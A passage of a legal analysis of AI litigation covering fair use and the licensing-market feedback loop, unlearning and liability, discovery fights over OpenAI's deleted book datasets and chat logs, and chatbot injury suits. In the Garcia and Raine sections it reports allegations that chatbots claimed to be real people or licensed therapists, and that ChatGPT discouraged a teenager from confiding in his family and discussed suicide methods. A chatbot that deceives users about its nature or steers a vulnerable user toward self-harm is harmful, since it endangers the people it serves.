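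3. The licences become normal practice, and a market for them appears.
4. Judges see the market, count the lost fees as harm to the copyright owner, and find that the use is not fair.

The next company then has a stronger reason to buy a licence. Gibson called this doctrinal feedback. It can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and it gives copyright owners a right that no legislature decided to give them.

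The earlier cost model shows how the process could spread among AI developers. With a 10 per cent chance of losing in court, the developer copied a collection of books because the expected cost was $45 million, against $50 million for a licence. If several rivals then buy licences, the developer's lawyers raise the chance of losing to 12 per cent because a judge could point to those sales. The expected cost of copying rises to $51 million, so the developer also buys a licence, and that purchase becomes evidence against the next developer that copies.

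In its 1994 decision against Texaco, an example of the fourth step, the Second Circuit counted publishers' lost licence fees partly because the Copyright Clearance Center had begun selling licences to photocopy journal articles. The court tried to limit the effect by counting only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The market for AI training data, with hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, now fits that description much better than it did in 2020.

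Copyright owners have started to use the deals in this way. AI Coalition for Data Integrity, a group of rights holders, filed a brief in the Ross appeal arguing that Ross's copying undermined an established licensing market for AI training data. But Ross did its copying before Thomson Reuters sued it in May 2020, more than three years before OpenAI's deal with the Associated Press. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Kupferschmid (2026) argues in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* that licensing supports the industry. Each deal that rights holders publicise strengthens that argument. If a judge accepts the Texaco reasoning, each deal also strengthens their claims against companies that have not paid.

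### The reason not to buy the first licence

Meta's director of engineering had noticed that a developer relying on fair use for millions of books might weaken its defence by paying for a few of them. Suppose a developer could license one publisher's list for $5 million, but its lawyers think the purchase would raise its chance of losing a $300 million claim over all the other books from 10 to 13 per cent. The extra 3 points add $9 million to its expected losses, so the licence effectively costs $14 million. The publisher may think the developer is refusing a reasonable price, when the developer is protecting its defence against claims over the other books.

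The fear of licensing "one single book" was legally exaggerated. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap parody, the Supreme Court said that asking for permission and being refused does not count against fair use. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that Ross relied on *Campbell* at the June 2026 hearing. A licence can still be evidence of a market, but Judges Chhabria and Alsup both refused to count lost training fees as market harm. Before either judge, Meta could have bought licences without weakening its defence on that ground.

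Refusing to buy training data also does little to show that no market for it exists once rivals have bought some, as Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all did.

The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross weakens this strategy further. Mills quotes the panel as finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". The panel noted that Thomson Reuters trained its own products on the headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves identified one of them as WestSearch Plus, an AI search function in Westlaw. The panel also held that the lack of licences to other companies did not disprove a market. On this reasoning, an owner that has never sold a training licence can still claim that it lost a potential licence sale.

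In 2023 Judge Bibas left the question of market effect to a jury. In 2025 he reversed himself because, as Skadden explained, Ross had not produced enough evidence that there was no potential market for training data. A developer therefore has to show that a market neither exists nor is likely to develop, which is difficult while its competitors are announcing deals for such data.

A developer's payment for training material can support the copyright owner's case, even if it looks helpful to the developer. Thomson Reuters refused to license its headnotes to Ross, which then paid another company for training material. Sterne Kessler reported that this payment was offered at the hearing as evidence that a market existed. On appeal, Ross accepted responsibility for the copying done by its contractor, LegalEase, so a developer that buys a ready-made dataset may bear the legal risk itself.

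The ruling therefore speeds up Gibson's feedback, because judges in the Third Circuit can count a licensing market before the cautious companies buy licences. Developers also gain less by refusing to buy, because refusing no longer stops judges from counting that market. Both effects push developers towards licences, at least where their product competes with the copyright owner's.

That condition could limit the ruling a great deal. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the panel's finding of market harm to the fact that Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw, without relying on lost licence fees. If later judges read the decision the same way, the passage on licences will add little. The panel also gave weight to the free alternatives. Ross could have written its training questions from about ten million court opinions that nobody owns, but used the headnotes because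 that was quicker. As Brinsa quotes the court, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Internal messages in which staff call licences slow or expensive, such as those at Meta, look worse in light of that sentence. Chatbot developers can answer that no free collection of modern novels exists.

### Why later fixes do not cancel the original copying

A developer that has trained a model on unlicensed works may try to fix the problem by filtering protected text out of the model's output, or by using machine unlearning, a set of methods that alter a trained model to remove the influence of particular data. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that neither method removes liability for what the developer did during training.

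Their main argument is that a developer infringes copyright at the moment it makes an unauthorised copy, and nothing it does later can change that. Copyright gives owners the exclusive right to reproduce a work. Downloading a book to a server makes a copy, and training makes more because the computers load the text into memory. In 1993 the Ninth Circuit held that loading software into memory counts as copying. Utsunomiya and colleagues compare the developer to a thief who returns stolen goods, which may earn a lighter sentence but does not undo the theft.

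To make the argument as strong as possible, they assume that unlearning works perfectly. The altered model gives exactly the same outputs, with the same probabilities, as a model retrained from scratch without the disputed works:

P*(y|x) = P(y|x; retrained model)

Here x is any prompt, y is any response and P* describes the altered model. Even then, they say, the developer remains liable for the copies it made on the way.

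Alsup had reached much the same view of Anthropic's purchases. He wrote that Anthropic's buying a book after pirating it "will not absolve it of liability for the theft", though it might affect the size of the damages. Anthropic still paid $1.5 billion over its past downloads. Statutory damages are awarded per work, so a filter added later cannot reduce the number of works and can only give a jury a reason to award less for each one.

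The argument assumes, however, that training without a licence is infringement. Under section 107, fair use is not infringement, so if training was fair there is nothing to cure. Alsup and Chhabria both held that it was fair. Utsunomiya and colleagues answer that generative models compete with the works they train on, and cite the 2023 decision in the Ross case, but that decision left the question to a jury. The 2025 ruling and the Third Circuit's judgment support them better, though both concern a search tool that did not generate text.

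They also go too far in calling filters irrelevant to infringement, because judges consider how a company uses its copies when they decide whether the copying was fair. Chhabria and Alsup both gave weight to the fact that users received no substantial part of the plaintiffs' books. Filters built in before release are part of the use the judge assesses. Filters added after a complaint probably help less, because the developer has already used the model without them, but they still prevent new claims over what the model writes.

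The paper also argues that the model itself may be an infringing copy. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a stable file, and researchers can sometimes extract passages of training text from them. On this view, a developer that keeps the model keeps the copy, even if filters block some of its output. The argument works against filters, which don't change the weights, but it is weaker against the perfect unlearning that Utsunomiya and colleagues assume. After such unlearning, no prompt could draw more of a book out of the model than out of one that had never trained on it, so they would have to show that someone could recover the text from the weights in another way.

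Courts outside the United States have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a High Court judge in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

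Utsunomiya and colleagues point out that, besides infringing copyright, a developer may break a contract, for example by training a commercial model on data licensed only for research. Fair use is no defence to breach of contract. They also argue that courts should take away the developer's gains, including the time and money it saved, and in some cases order it to delete the model. They cite the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 case against Everalbum, a photo app, which had to destroy algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Anthropic's settlement did not require it to destroy any models.

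One proposed alternative to unlearning is for developers to save copies of a model throughout training. If a source later proves to be unlawful, the developer returns to the last version that had not trained on it and continues with clean data. That would give much better proof of removal than unlearning, but developers usually mix their sources together from the start of the main training run. The last clean version may therefore be so early that returning to it would cost nearly as much as training a new model. The method is more practical for sources added late, such as a specialist collection for final tuning.

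If copying is a completed act, the right to sue over it can also expire. US copyright owners have three years to sue, but many courts count from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. A developer that keeps the sources of its training data secret can therefore delay the deadline.

### Who can afford lawful data

Large developers can absorb the cost of licences much more easily than small ones. The News Corp deal averages about $50 million a year, which is half a per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year but more than a start-up with $20 million in revenue could afford. Lawsuits also burden small developers more, because legal costs do not shrink in proportion to the defendant's size. Ross closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the case, as Brinsa notes. The Third Circuit ruled five years later. By its own account, Ross had taken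 only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes.

Established companies also benefit from having started earlier. OpenAI trained GPT-3, and Meta trained early versions of Llama, when pirated books were easy to obtain and nobody had yet paid a large sum for using them. A new company has to pay for the books or take a risk that is now much better understood. Utsunomiya and colleagues describe this as a head start that companies keep even if they delete the source files.

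Developers who publish their datasets usually cannot include licensed books, because a licence normally forbids the buyer to pass the content on. Buying and scanning books may not let them publish the text either, because Alsup approved Anthropic's scans partly because they stayed inside the company. So ten small developers that wanted the same million books would each have to buy and scan their own copies.

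Developers can use works that are free of copyright restrictions. In June 2025 Harvard released nearly a million public domain books from its library, with funding from Microsoft and OpenAI. The same month a group led by the non-profit lab EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed and public domain text. The group trained seven-billion-parameter models on it that performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. This shows that lawful training is possible on a small scale. But US copyright has expired only on works published before 1931, and old books are a poor source on modern medicine or software.

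Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest data trusts, organisations that would license many owners' works together on fair and standard terms. These would spare a small developer the cost of negotiating with thousands of authors, a difficulty that also contributed to the failure of Meta's licensing talks. The trusts would make data affordable to small companies only if the fee rose with the buyer's revenue, because only companies that can already pay for licences could afford a flat fee high enough to satisfy publishers.

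## What developers write down, keep and reveal about training data

Most of what outsiders know about how Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got their books comes from lawsuits. Authors obtained internal messages and file lists in discovery, and judges then quoted them in public opinions. A developer that expects a lawsuit therefore has to consider how its records would affect the case, because proof that it bought its books or an engineer's frank message about piracy may change what it pays by hundreds of millions of dollars.

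### How discovery works in a training-data case

A company must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may matter in a lawsuit, even if nobody has asked for it yet. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 employment case, a New York judge explained that a company must then suspend routine deletion and put a "litigation hold" on relevant files. The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023 and four weeks later wrote to remind it to keep evidence, including the text that ChatGPT produced for users.

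In February 2024 the Times made a written request for a list of every item in OpenAI's training datasets. Federal rules limit discovery to material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, so the parties negotiate over each request and take their disagreements to a judge. In the OpenAI cases, that is usually Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pre-trial disputes for Judge Stein. Judge Stein can set aside her orders only if they are clearly wrong or contrary to law.

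Training data is too large to copy easily, and developers treat it as a trade secret. OpenAI let the publishers inspect its data in a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set of computers in one room in San Francisco. In November 2024, after the publishers had spent more than 150 hours on the inspection, their programs and search results were lost from one machine. The publishers blamed OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI replied that the publishers had requested a settings change that wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that they only had to run the searches again.

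OpenAI later did more of the searching itself, looking for the articles' web addresses and for six-word sequences from them. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, note that this method can miss articles that other sites paraphrased or quoted briefly.

Lawyers also question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions. A plaintiff can require a company to choose and prepare someone to speak for it on listed topics. OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, had to testify again. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that OpenAI had not properly prepared him and that its lawyers' objections had helped to frustrate the questioning.

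A protective order limits what each side may do with the other's documents, which usually become public only when someone files them with the court and the judge declines to seal them. In January 2025 Judge Chhabria refused to let Meta black out passages about LibGen in *Kadrey*, writing that the company wanted to avoid "negative publicity". Documents from one case can also help plaintiffs in another. A journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came to light in Elon Musk's suit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to give portions of it to the copyright plaintiffs.

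### Destroyed evidence and legal advice

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may do what is necessary to cure the harm. The judge may tell jurors to assume that the missing information was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. If a party disobeys a discovery order, a different part of Rule 37 lets the judge treat a disputed fact as proved.

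Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A developer can refuse to reveal what it asked its lawyers about LibGen, but can still be required to say whether it downloaded LibGen. It can lose the privilege by revealing part of the advice or by relying on the advice in its defence. The privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud.

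### OpenAI's deleted books

Authors suing OpenAI say in a brief (Class Plaintiffs, *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025) that the company's staff knew Books1 and Books2 as "LibGen1" and "LibGen2", and that these are the only training datasets OpenAI has ever deleted.

OpenAI's account of the deletion changed several times. In March 2024 its outside lawyers wrote that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025 Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer, testified that lawyers had taken part in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel then told him to answer no more questions about it. In June 2025 the authors asked for all the reasons for the deletion. Three days later OpenAI tried to replace its earlier letters with versions that left out "non-use". By the end of July it claimed that all its reasons were privileged.

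OpenAI's staff had discussed deleting the pirated book datasets in a Slack channel that was first called "excise-libgen" and included lawyers. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang read the messages and found that most contained no request for legal advice, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets*. On 1 October 2025 she ordered OpenAI to hand over most of the Slack messages and emails in dispute.

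On 24 November she went further and ordered OpenAI to disclose its in-house lawyers' messages from 2022 about the deletion and LibGen. She held that OpenAI had waived privilege by giving "non-use" as a reason for the deletion and then changing its position. She also reasoned that a company that denies wilful infringement is claiming to have acted in good faith, so its opponents may examine its state of mind. She wrote that the messages were "likely probative of willfulness". A finding of wilful infringement would raise the maximum damages per work.

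In his *Opinion & Order* of 6 February, Judge Stein (2026) set aside the November order. He held that OpenAI could not have waived privilege by saying it deleted files because nobody used them, since that statement reveals no legal advice. He called OpenAI's later wording "inartful" and one of its instructions to Trinh improper, but thought neither justified a waiver. He also held that denying wilfulness, which the authors have to prove, is different from claiming a good-faith belief that the conduct was lawful.

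OpenAI kept its lawyers' messages private by telling Stein that it would not present a good-faith defence, so its employees cannot testify that they believed their conduct was legal. It also gave up the chance to reduce the minimum award from $750 to $200 per work as an innocent infringer, which would save $55 million on 100,000 works. Losing the testimony will probably hurt OpenAI more, because jurors will read the Slack messages without hearing it.

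OpenAI recovered versions of both datasets and handed them over, which weakens the authors' complaint about lost evidence. The authors say these versions are incomplete, and in July 2026 they were planning a motion for sanctions. They would also have to show that in mid-2022, about a year before any author sued it, OpenAI should have foreseen a lawsuit.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out how often it repeats their articles to users. Conversations that contain no articles also bear on fair use, because they show what people use ChatGPT for.

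On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, and Altman called for an "AI privilege" for conversations with chatbots. Stein left the order in place in June. In October, after the parties reached an agreement, Wang ended the duty to keep new chats, effective 26 September.

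The parties also argued about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI writes in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The publishers later asked for 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that this sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted chats, temporary chats and business customers' logs.

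The publishers' expert expected 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of conversations to contain relevant output. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million, or 1,200 to 7,200 in one of 120 million. OpenAI (2025) used the same estimate to argue in a letter to Wang that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample was irrelevant. Both sides' arithmetic is right, but a small percentage does not show that the copying was trivial. Even at the lowest rate, ten billion conversations would include 100,000 relevant ones.

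OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that matched. In a letter quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), the company said that courts do not let people suing Google read through the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. Wang rejected the proposal in November 2025. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she relied on: the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, adding that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

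OpenAI's privacy objection has some merit, because a person who describes an illness or a divorce in detail may be recognisable without a name. But under the protective order, the conversations are read mainly by lawyers and experts, who risk punishment if they disclose what they read.

Wang and the Times also pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to produce five million conversations in another case. OpenAI correctly objected that Anthropic's decision set no precedent, but the decision still made it harder for OpenAI to call the request unreasonable.

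OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions across about 15.4 million logs, an average of more than 1,200 per log. Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI produced a more readable version on 22 January, a week before the end of fact discovery. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations.

In July 2026 the publishers, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its logs for their articles, although it had built tools to do so for an internal project called Giraffe and had 78 million anonymised conversations ready by June 2023. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order, and that it replaced more than a million deleted conversations in the sample, and another 731,402 after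 a processing error. Much of the testimony they rely on is blacked out in the public copy of the motion.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the news outlets' allegations "blatantly false", according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told the court in August that the publishers wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

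The publishers want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to instruct the jury that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. If he agrees, OpenAI could no longer argue that it found only 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million logs. Its handling of the evidence would have increased its legal risk, regardless of how much copying the logs contain.

### What to write down and how long to keep it

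In *Bartz*, Anthropic's records supported its fair use defence for the print books it had bought, but Judge Alsup was able to certify a class because those records also included the catalogues it had downloaded with the pirated files.

Lawsuits encourage careful record-keeping mainly among developers that have pirated few works. Suppose a developer has trained on 100,000 registered books and bought 90,000 of them. With good records, it can limit a piracy claim to 10,000 books, or $31 million at the *Bartz* rate of about $3,100 each. Without good records, it may be unable to show which books it bought, and the claim could reach $310 million. A developer that pirated all 100,000 would gain nothing from such records, which would help authors match its files with copyright registrations.

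Frank internal messages carry a similar risk. The *Kadrey* litigation revealed the Meta director's warning that licensing even a single book would undercut a fair use defence. A company can reduce the risk by discussing such questions only with its lawyers, but in the dispute over OpenAI's Slack channel, copying in a lawyer did not protect ordinary discussion among staff. Real requests for legal advice stayed private, on condition that OpenAI did not defend itself by arguing that it had believed its conduct was lawful.

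Little is known about how developers have changed their habits in response. OpenAI consulted lawyers before deleting its book datasets in 2022, but the disputes over its records had not yet begun. It already erased chats marked for deletion after 30 days, and when Wang ordered it to keep them, it fought to resume deleting them. The court papers do not show that any developer shortened its retention periods because of a lawsuit.

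Lawyers' advice is easier to find. Anderson Kill told clients that the order to produce chat logs matters to any organisation that uses AI tools internally, since a court may order it to produce its logs too. Litigation lawyers commonly advise companies to delete files on a fixed schedule, to stop deleting them when a lawsuit becomes likely, and to keep legal questions separate from technical discussion, though some clients ignore such advice.

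A short retention period is also of limited use to the largest developers. Anthropic faces so many copyright suits that it probably has to preserve most of its records about training data for at least one of them. A start-up that nobody has sued can delete more freely. But after more than a hundred suits against AI developers, a company that trains on unlicensed books would find it hard to persuade a judge that it had not expected to be sued.

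### Why technical reports stopped listing training data

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the name, size and share of the training mix for each of five datasets. The entries for Books1 and Books2 did not mention the pirate library LibGen. But in June 2023, writers suing OpenAI used the token count for Books2 to estimate that it held about 294,000 titles, and argued that only pirate libraries offered that many.

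Meta's February 2023 paper on the first Llama model listed every source of the model's training data, including Books3, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* relied on that list when they sued in July. Authors later sued Nvidia, Mosaic, Bloomberg and Apple, each of which had named Books3 or a larger collection containing it in documents about its own models.

By mid-2023, developers had begun to publish less about their training data. OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 withheld details of the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason it kept the model's size secret. He did not answer when the reporter asked whether the data included pirated material. Meta released Llama 2 without a list of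 sources, eleven days after the *Kadrey* plaintiffs sued. It said it withheld the data mix "for competitive reasons", according to Cen and colleagues. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta wanted to avoid scrutiny from the people whose books it had copied.

Secrecy has since become normal. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave developers an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in December 2025, though it changed its criteria in between.

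Competition explains why developers began keeping training data secret better than fear of copyright suits does. OpenAI published the GPT-4 report three months before any author sued the company, although programmers had already sued it over code. Besides details of the training data, the report left out the model's size and the computing power used, which no copyright owner could sue over.

Legal risk probably explains more of what Meta did. It kept publishing its models' weights and detailed descriptions of their design, and withheld mainly the sources of its data, which authors most wanted to know. Rivals wanted to know them too, so competition may also be a reason. Developers' stated reasons cannot settle the question, because a company that admitted hiding its sources from potential plaintiffs would be giving them evidence. But authors have repeatedly sued developers that named Books3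 as training data, so a developer that used unlicensed books now has a strong reason not to resume listing them, except where disclosure statutes require it.

### Plaintiffs who cannot get the evidence

The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies. Few plaintiffs can afford that. Cen and colleagues also argue that many claims about AI systems fail before trial because the defendant holds the evidence. A judge will not order disclosure until the plaintiff explains why the material matters, and the plaintiff often cannot explain that without seeing it. They call the result the "privatization of proof".

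Cen and colleagues' clearest examples predate chatbots. TrueAllele is a program that calculates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a suspect. In a 2015 case, a California appeals court denied a defendant access to its source code, reasoning that published descriptions of the method were enough. In 2021, a New Jersey court ordered disclosure in another case. The defence there could point to FST, a similar program whose code had been released under an earlier court order and turned out to contain a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which a party sought TrueAllele's code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

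Companies also argue that their software only advises human decision-makers. State Farm made this argument when Black homeowners accused it of subjecting their insurance claims to more scrutiny. The health insurer UnitedHealth said the same of a tool that predicts how much care patients need, but part of the lawsuit over the tool survived because the company had promised that physicians would make the decisions.

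Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges. The judge first asks whether the plaintiff can prove the claim with the access it already has, and whether it could do so with the defendant's access. Disclosure makes sense only if the answers are no and yes. The judge then compares the request with a baseline, the least access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the basic elements of its claim. The request passes if

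B ÷ R ≥ B₀ ÷ R₀

where B is the benefit of the requested access to the plaintiff, R is the risk to the defendant, and B₀ and R₀ are the same quantities for the baseline. Finally, the defendant may offer a substitute that would prove the same point. OpenAI's offer to hand over only matching conversations would probably fail that last step, because the other conversations also bear on fair use.

The comparison of benefit and risk is the weakest part of the test, because it depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. Cen and colleagues define the benefit as what the plaintiff would have to spend to recreate the access. Suppose the baseline is permission to put questions to the model, which is worth $500,000 to a publisher and creates a risk of $100,000 for the developer, a ratio of 5. The publisher also asks for the model's weights, which would cost $100 million to recreate. If a leak would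 cost the developer $1 billion and has a 5 per cent chance, the risk is $50 million and the request fails because its ratio of 2 is below the baseline. If the chance is 1 per cent, the ratio is 10 and the request passes. The developer knows far more than the publisher about how likely a leak is, so the test restores some of the imbalance it is meant to correct.

The study also cannot show how often missing evidence defeats a good claim. Cen and colleagues started from cases they knew and followed citations, so they probably found more disputes over access than a random sample would contain.

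They would also let a developer refuse all access to its training data if it accepts that the jury may assume the data would hurt its case. The developer could then lose the case without revealing what the data contained.

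## How injury suits and state enforcement change products

Unlike copyright suits, which concern what a developer copied to build a model, injury suits concern what the finished product did to a user. Since October 2024, chatbot companies facing injury suits have changed their products before any court ordered them to. They have restricted teenagers' accounts, added parental controls and, in one case, stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations.

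### The claims and what they can cost

Most of the suits combine several claims:

- Negligence: the company owed its users reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm.
- Defective design: the way the company built the product made it unreasonably dangerous. Under strict liability, the plaintiff need not prove that the company was careless.
- Failure to warn: the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users or their parents.
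- Deceptive practices: the company misled consumers, for example by calling the product safe. State attorneys general can sue over this as well as consumers.

For the first three, plaintiffs have to prove that the product caused an injury, which is hard after a suicide because the company can point to illness or trouble at home. An attorney general who sues over deception usually has to prove only that the company misled people. State suits can therefore address dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, the near misses that Yu and Hutson found largely absent from federal opinions.

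In an injury suit, the jury decides how much to award for lost earnings, suffering and grief, since the law sets no fixed sum per victim. It may add punitive damages if the company consciously disregarded a danger. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

Suppose a family has a 20 per cent chance of winning $5 million, and a jury that sides with the family has a 25 per cent chance of adding $20 million in punitive damages. The company's expected loss is

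0.20 × ($5 million + 0.25 × $20 million) = $2 million

If the company changes nothing and another user dies, the second family can point to the first suit as proof that the company knew of the danger. If that raises the chance of punitive damages to 75 per cent, the expected loss doubles to $4 million. Exposure in an injury case can grow for as long as the product stays the same, whereas in a copyright case the number of works is fixed once the copying is over.

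States can also seek civil penalties for each violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations. Arizona's consumer fraud law allows up to $10,000 per wilful violation. If 100,000 teenagers saw one false safety claim and the judge counted each teenager as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. Iowa allows up to $40,000 per violation, but its statute does not treat conduct as several violations merely because the company repeated it to more people, so the same claim might cost $40,000 there.

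### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them created by users. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and had rehired the founders.

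The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. In May 2025, she assumed Garcia's allegations were true and let every claim against the company continue except one for intentional infliction of emotional distress (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025).

Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, which has protected the makers of violent games and films from product liability. Conway avoided this rule by separating what the characters said from how the company had designed the app. She held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design. Garcia had alleged that the app did not check ages, offered no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms. Other plaintiffs could learn from Conway's reasoning how to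 plead such a case, and other developers could draw from it a rough list of features to change.

She also held that the company had a duty of care because it released an app with foreseeable risks that it could control. On deception, she relied on allegations that characters insisted they were real people and some posed as licensed therapists.

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She thought the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing only for herself, asked whether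 a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to a language model.

Some coverage made Conway's ruling sound final. The full headline of AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* said she had rejected arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights. Conway had only declined to accept the defence at that stage, before seeing any evidence. Her refusal was necessary to the result, so it was not dicta, but it did not settle the question even in her own court. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called her analysis cursory and urged her to allow an immediate appeal. The parties settled before any appeals court decided the point.

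In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the order's main effect would be more cases from plaintiffs' lawyers, whatever their outcome.

Character.AI made its first changes before the order, so the order could not have caused them. On the day Garcia sued, the company announced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, it announced further limits for teenagers. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* also describes hourly reminders for all users and planned parental controls.

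The largest change came a year after the suit and five months after the order. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI said that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the loss at about 10 per cent of the company's 20 million users, and quoted the company's explanation, in which it cited news reports and questions from regulators but no lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had begun an inquiry in September into seven companies' chatbots and children, and two senators had announced a bill on the subject on 28 October. The lawsuits are a good explanation for the 2024 changes but one of several for the ban, though they had helped to bring the issue to regulators' attention.

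On 7 January 2026 the defendants settled with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the families secured product changes beyond those the company had already made. The company and the families' lawyers said they would encourage the rest of the industry to adopt similar standards.

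Nine months later Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company told the court its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to the filing. The company wrote in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits but not a state's enforcement of its safety laws, so a buyer would have to satisfy the states.

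### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT, which Adam had first used for schoolwork, became his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and discussed methods of suicide with him. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but had not ended the conversations. Their claims included defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

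| Date | Outside event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | | Added reminders to take a break |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue | Admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations; promised parental controls |
| 2 September 2025 | | Promised the controls within a month, and a switch to slower reasoning models for sensitive conversations |
| 11 September 2025 | FTC opens its inquiry into seven companies | |
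| 16 September 2025 | Adam's father testifies in the Senate | Announced a system to estimate users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | | Launched parental controls |
| January 2026 | | Began to roll out age estimation |
| August 2026 | Florida had sued in June | Launched ChatGPT for Teens |

OpenAI introduced break reminders before the suit, so it was already responding to concerns about heavy use. It promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and delivered them 34 days later, before any judge had ruled in the case. OpenAI probably did not devise the controls in a single day, so the suit explains their timing better than it explains the idea. Age estimation took longer, and by the time it arrived the FTC and Congress were asking the same questions as the Raines.

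### The suits of 2026

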